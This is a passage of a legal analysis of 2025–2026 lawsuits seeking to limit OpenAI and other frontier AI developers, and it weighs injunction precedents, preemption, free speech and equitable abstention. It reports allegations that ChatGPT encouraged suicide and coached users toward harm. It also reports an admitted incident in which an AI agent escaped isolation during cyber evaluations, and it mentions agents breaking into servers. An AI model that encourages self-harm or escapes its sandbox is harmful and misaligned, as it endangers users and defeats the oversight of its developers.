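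Florida's case is mainly about people who have already been hurt. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted to it. OpenAI said in a statement reported by News From The States that it had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts a user's age.

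In September 2026 Florida went further and asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, and that it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The voluntary pause lets OpenAI argue that no order is necessary, but courts are wary of that argument because a company can resume what it was doing once the case ends.

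In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

| Suit | Harm alleged | Limit on development sought | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, May 2025 | Possible damage to Hawaii's economy, culture and infrastructure | No OpenAI services in Hawaii without safety measures | Dismissed in September 2025, with leave to amend four claims |
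| Florida, June 2026 | Shootings, suicides and addiction among children | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Motion of September 2026 still pending in mid-November |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Users coached to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | No ruling reported |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, help with bioweapons, loss of control | No models beyond each company's best current one | No ruling reported |

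The states have the strongest evidence of injury, but the order they want has the loosest connection to it. If ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice, a judge can order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers teenagers. It is much less clear why the same wrong would justify a ban on self-improving models. The states would have to show that such models make harmful advice more likely. They would also have to explain how anyone could check that a model is "aligned with human values", since researchers have no accepted test for that.

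Florida's request for outside oversight is easier to defend. It does not require the judge to say which models are safe, and courts already appoint similar monitors to check whether companies obey consumer protection orders. The judge would still have to decide what the overseer could veto.

### Stopping a danger before it causes harm

All these plaintiffs want a court order before a catastrophe happens, and courts can grant one. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a coal company wanted to remove the pillars of coal in its mine that held up the ground under a railway's tracks. The railway feared that the ground would give way. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the mining because a collapse could kill people on a passing train, even though nobody could say a collapse was certain.

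The case supports the principle, which AI plaintiffs need, that a judge should consider how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. But the danger was familiar. Engineers understood how removing pillars makes the ground sink, the railway could point to the tracks at risk, and the coal company had to give up only the coal in those pillars. A freeze on frontier models would stop the main business of some defendants to prevent something that has never happened. The decision is also 80 years old, and because it comes from a federal court, it does not bind state judges in California or Florida.

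Later courts have disagreed about how much severity can make up for uncertainty. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a hazardous waste site that was partly above an old mine, and to remove the waste, because the majority thought serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought it too strict to require a high probability when the possible harm was severe. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would much prefer Ryan's test, but it comes from a concurring opinion, which isn't binding.

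*Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975) may be the most realistic model for a court facing scientific doubt. A Minnesota company was dumping 67,000 tons of mining waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to several towns. The waste contained fibres similar to asbestos. A trial judge shut the plant down, but a federal appeals court let it reopen within days. The full appeals court later found that there was reasonable medical concern about the fibres, but no proof that they would probably make people ill. It ordered the company to stop dumping but gave it reasonable time to start disposing of its waste on land. The dumping ended in 1980.

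A judge who followed *Reserve Mining* might order developers to isolate their agents properly within six months and let them keep working in the meantime. That would not satisfy anyone who expects a catastrophe within those six months. The court in *Reserve Mining* could also rely on pollution statutes that applied to endangered health, and the nonprofits have no such statutes to rely on.

To stop development before a trial, the nonprofits would need a preliminary injunction. California judges consider the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This test is easier for plaintiffs to meet than the federal one. The judge must also normally make a private plaintiff post a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The bond for a freeze at five of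 the world's largest technology businesses could be billions of dollars, which no nonprofit could afford. Courts can usually excuse a state from posting a bond.

### Displacement and preemption

Developers will argue that AI policy belongs to the federal government and cite *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). In that case, several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five electricity producers, claiming that their greenhouse gas emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law, which is law made by federal judges. They wanted the judge to cap each producer's emissions and lower the cap every year.

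The Supreme Court rejected the claim without dissent because Congress had given the EPA power over these emissions, which displaced any judge-made federal rule. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that the claim would fail even if the EPA decided not to regulate, because Congress had still handed the subject to the agency. She also thought an agency was better equipped than a judge to set emission limits.

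The decision restricts AI suits less than it first appears to, because no federal statute gives an agency power over the safety of frontier models as the Clean Air Act does for emissions. The decision also applies only to federal common law, and every suit in the table relies on state law. But it does pose a risk for campaigners, because a weak federal statute that allowed an agency to regulate frontier AI, without requiring it to, could end any claim under federal common law even if the agency then did nothing.

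To defeat a claim under state law, a defendant has to show preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law on the subject. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said that preemption must come from the Constitution or a federal law, not from federal officials' priorities. President Trump's orders and the September accord are therefore poor grounds for it. The companies might cite the new talks with China and *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Court struck down a California insurance law because it interfered with the President's agreements with European governments. But those agreements were complete, and the United States has made no comparable agreement with China on AI.

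Congress could change this quickly by passing the FRONTIER Act with the override of state AI laws that its sponsors first proposed. Whether the override applied to the plaintiffs' nuisance and unfair competition claims would depend on its final wording.

### What Suncor v. Boulder could change

The Supreme Court may also make these claims harder to win, even without a new statute. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Suncor and ExxonMobil under state law, including nuisance law, for the local costs of climate change. The companies argued that federal law prevents a state court from awarding money for the effects of worldwide emissions. Colorado's highest court rejected that argument 5–2 in May 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal and asked the parties to address whether it has jurisdiction this early in the case.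 A decision is likely by the summer of 2027.

The Court's reasoning will matter more to AI plaintiffs than the result. If the oil companies win because the Clean Air Act covers emissions so thoroughly, AI developers will gain little, since no comparable federal statute covers AI. If the companies win because the Constitution bars states from applying their own law to a problem that crosses borders, AI developers can make nearly the same argument about catastrophic risk. If the Court finds that it lacks jurisdiction, the Colorado ruling will stand and the question will remain unresolved.

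Boulder is also asking for less than the nonprofits suing the AI companies. It wants money, which the oil companies could pay while continuing to sell oil. The nonprofits want a state judge to tell five companies what they may build for customers everywhere. If Boulder's claim troubled the Supreme Court, the nonprofits' claim would trouble it more.

The nonprofits have one good answer, based on *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987). In that case, Vermont residents sued a paper mill across Lake Champlain in New York. The Court held that federal law barred a nuisance claim under Vermont law but allowed one under the law of New York, where the pollution came from. If the Court kept that distinction, a suit under California law against companies that make their decisions in California would be safer than Florida's suit. The companies would reply that they train many of their models in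 data centres in other states.

### Free speech

Developers may argue that a ban on new models violates the First Amendment. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and chatbots produce text that people want to read. An order that stops speech before it happens, known as a prior restraint, is especially hard to justify.

The free-speech argument is weaker for models that take actions. An agent that breaks into a server is not expressing an opinion, and an order to keep it isolated during tests does not restrict what anyone can write. The law is unsettled even for chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech, in a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used them.

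Judges have occasionally restrained speech to prevent a catastrophe. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge granted the order because he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear annihilation, while wrongly ruling for the government would only limit the magazine's freedom to publish. Six months later, other people published much the same information and the government dropped the case. The nonprofits can use his reasoning about the two kinds of mistake. But he acted at the government's request and under a statute on nuclear secrets, and his order still failed because it could not reach everybody who had the information. A freeze on five developers could fail in the same way.

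### One judge and the whole industry

The objection most likely to succeed in San Francisco is that a single trial judge should not set AI policy for the country. California's version of this objection is equitable abstention, a doctrine that lets a judge refuse an injunction under the unfair competition law if granting it would mean deciding complex economic policy or taking over a regulator's work. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a court of appeal used the doctrine to dismiss a case that would have required a judge to decide how health insurers should share financial risk with doctors.

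A freeze on frontier models would involve a judge in far more policy than that. California's legislature is also active on the subject, and other states are trying different solutions. Faegre Drinker reports that Illinois has passed the first law requiring independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The companies can argue that legislatures are working on the problem and have so far preferred audits and reports to a ban.

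The nonprofits would answer that they are asking the judge to apply an existing law to five defendants, as judges routinely do, and that the defendants chose to operate nationally. They can also cite a CBS News report that company leaders Altman, Amodei and Musk have all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown. If each company is willing to slow down but afraid to go first, an order binding all five would reduce that fear. It would not remove the fear of competitors outside the lawsuit, and a chief executive who supports a slowdown in an interview may still oppose one designed by a judge.

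J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, argued in the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the Hugging Face incident should end the illusion that voluntary schemes can replace government rules. On that view, the lawsuit fills a gap until legislators act, and the plaintiffs could strengthen this argument by asking for an order that expires once a binding law takes effect.

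Plaintiffs could also ask for narrower orders. A judge who would not halt an industry might still order OpenAI to isolate its agents during cyber evaluations, let an independent expert check the isolation, and report any escape to the court. Each step would address an event that OpenAI has admitted, and the expert could tell whether the company had complied. The companies might also agree to such terms in a settlement, which a judge could then enforce. A settlement would make a few of the promises in the September accord legally binding, but the companies could still build more capable models.
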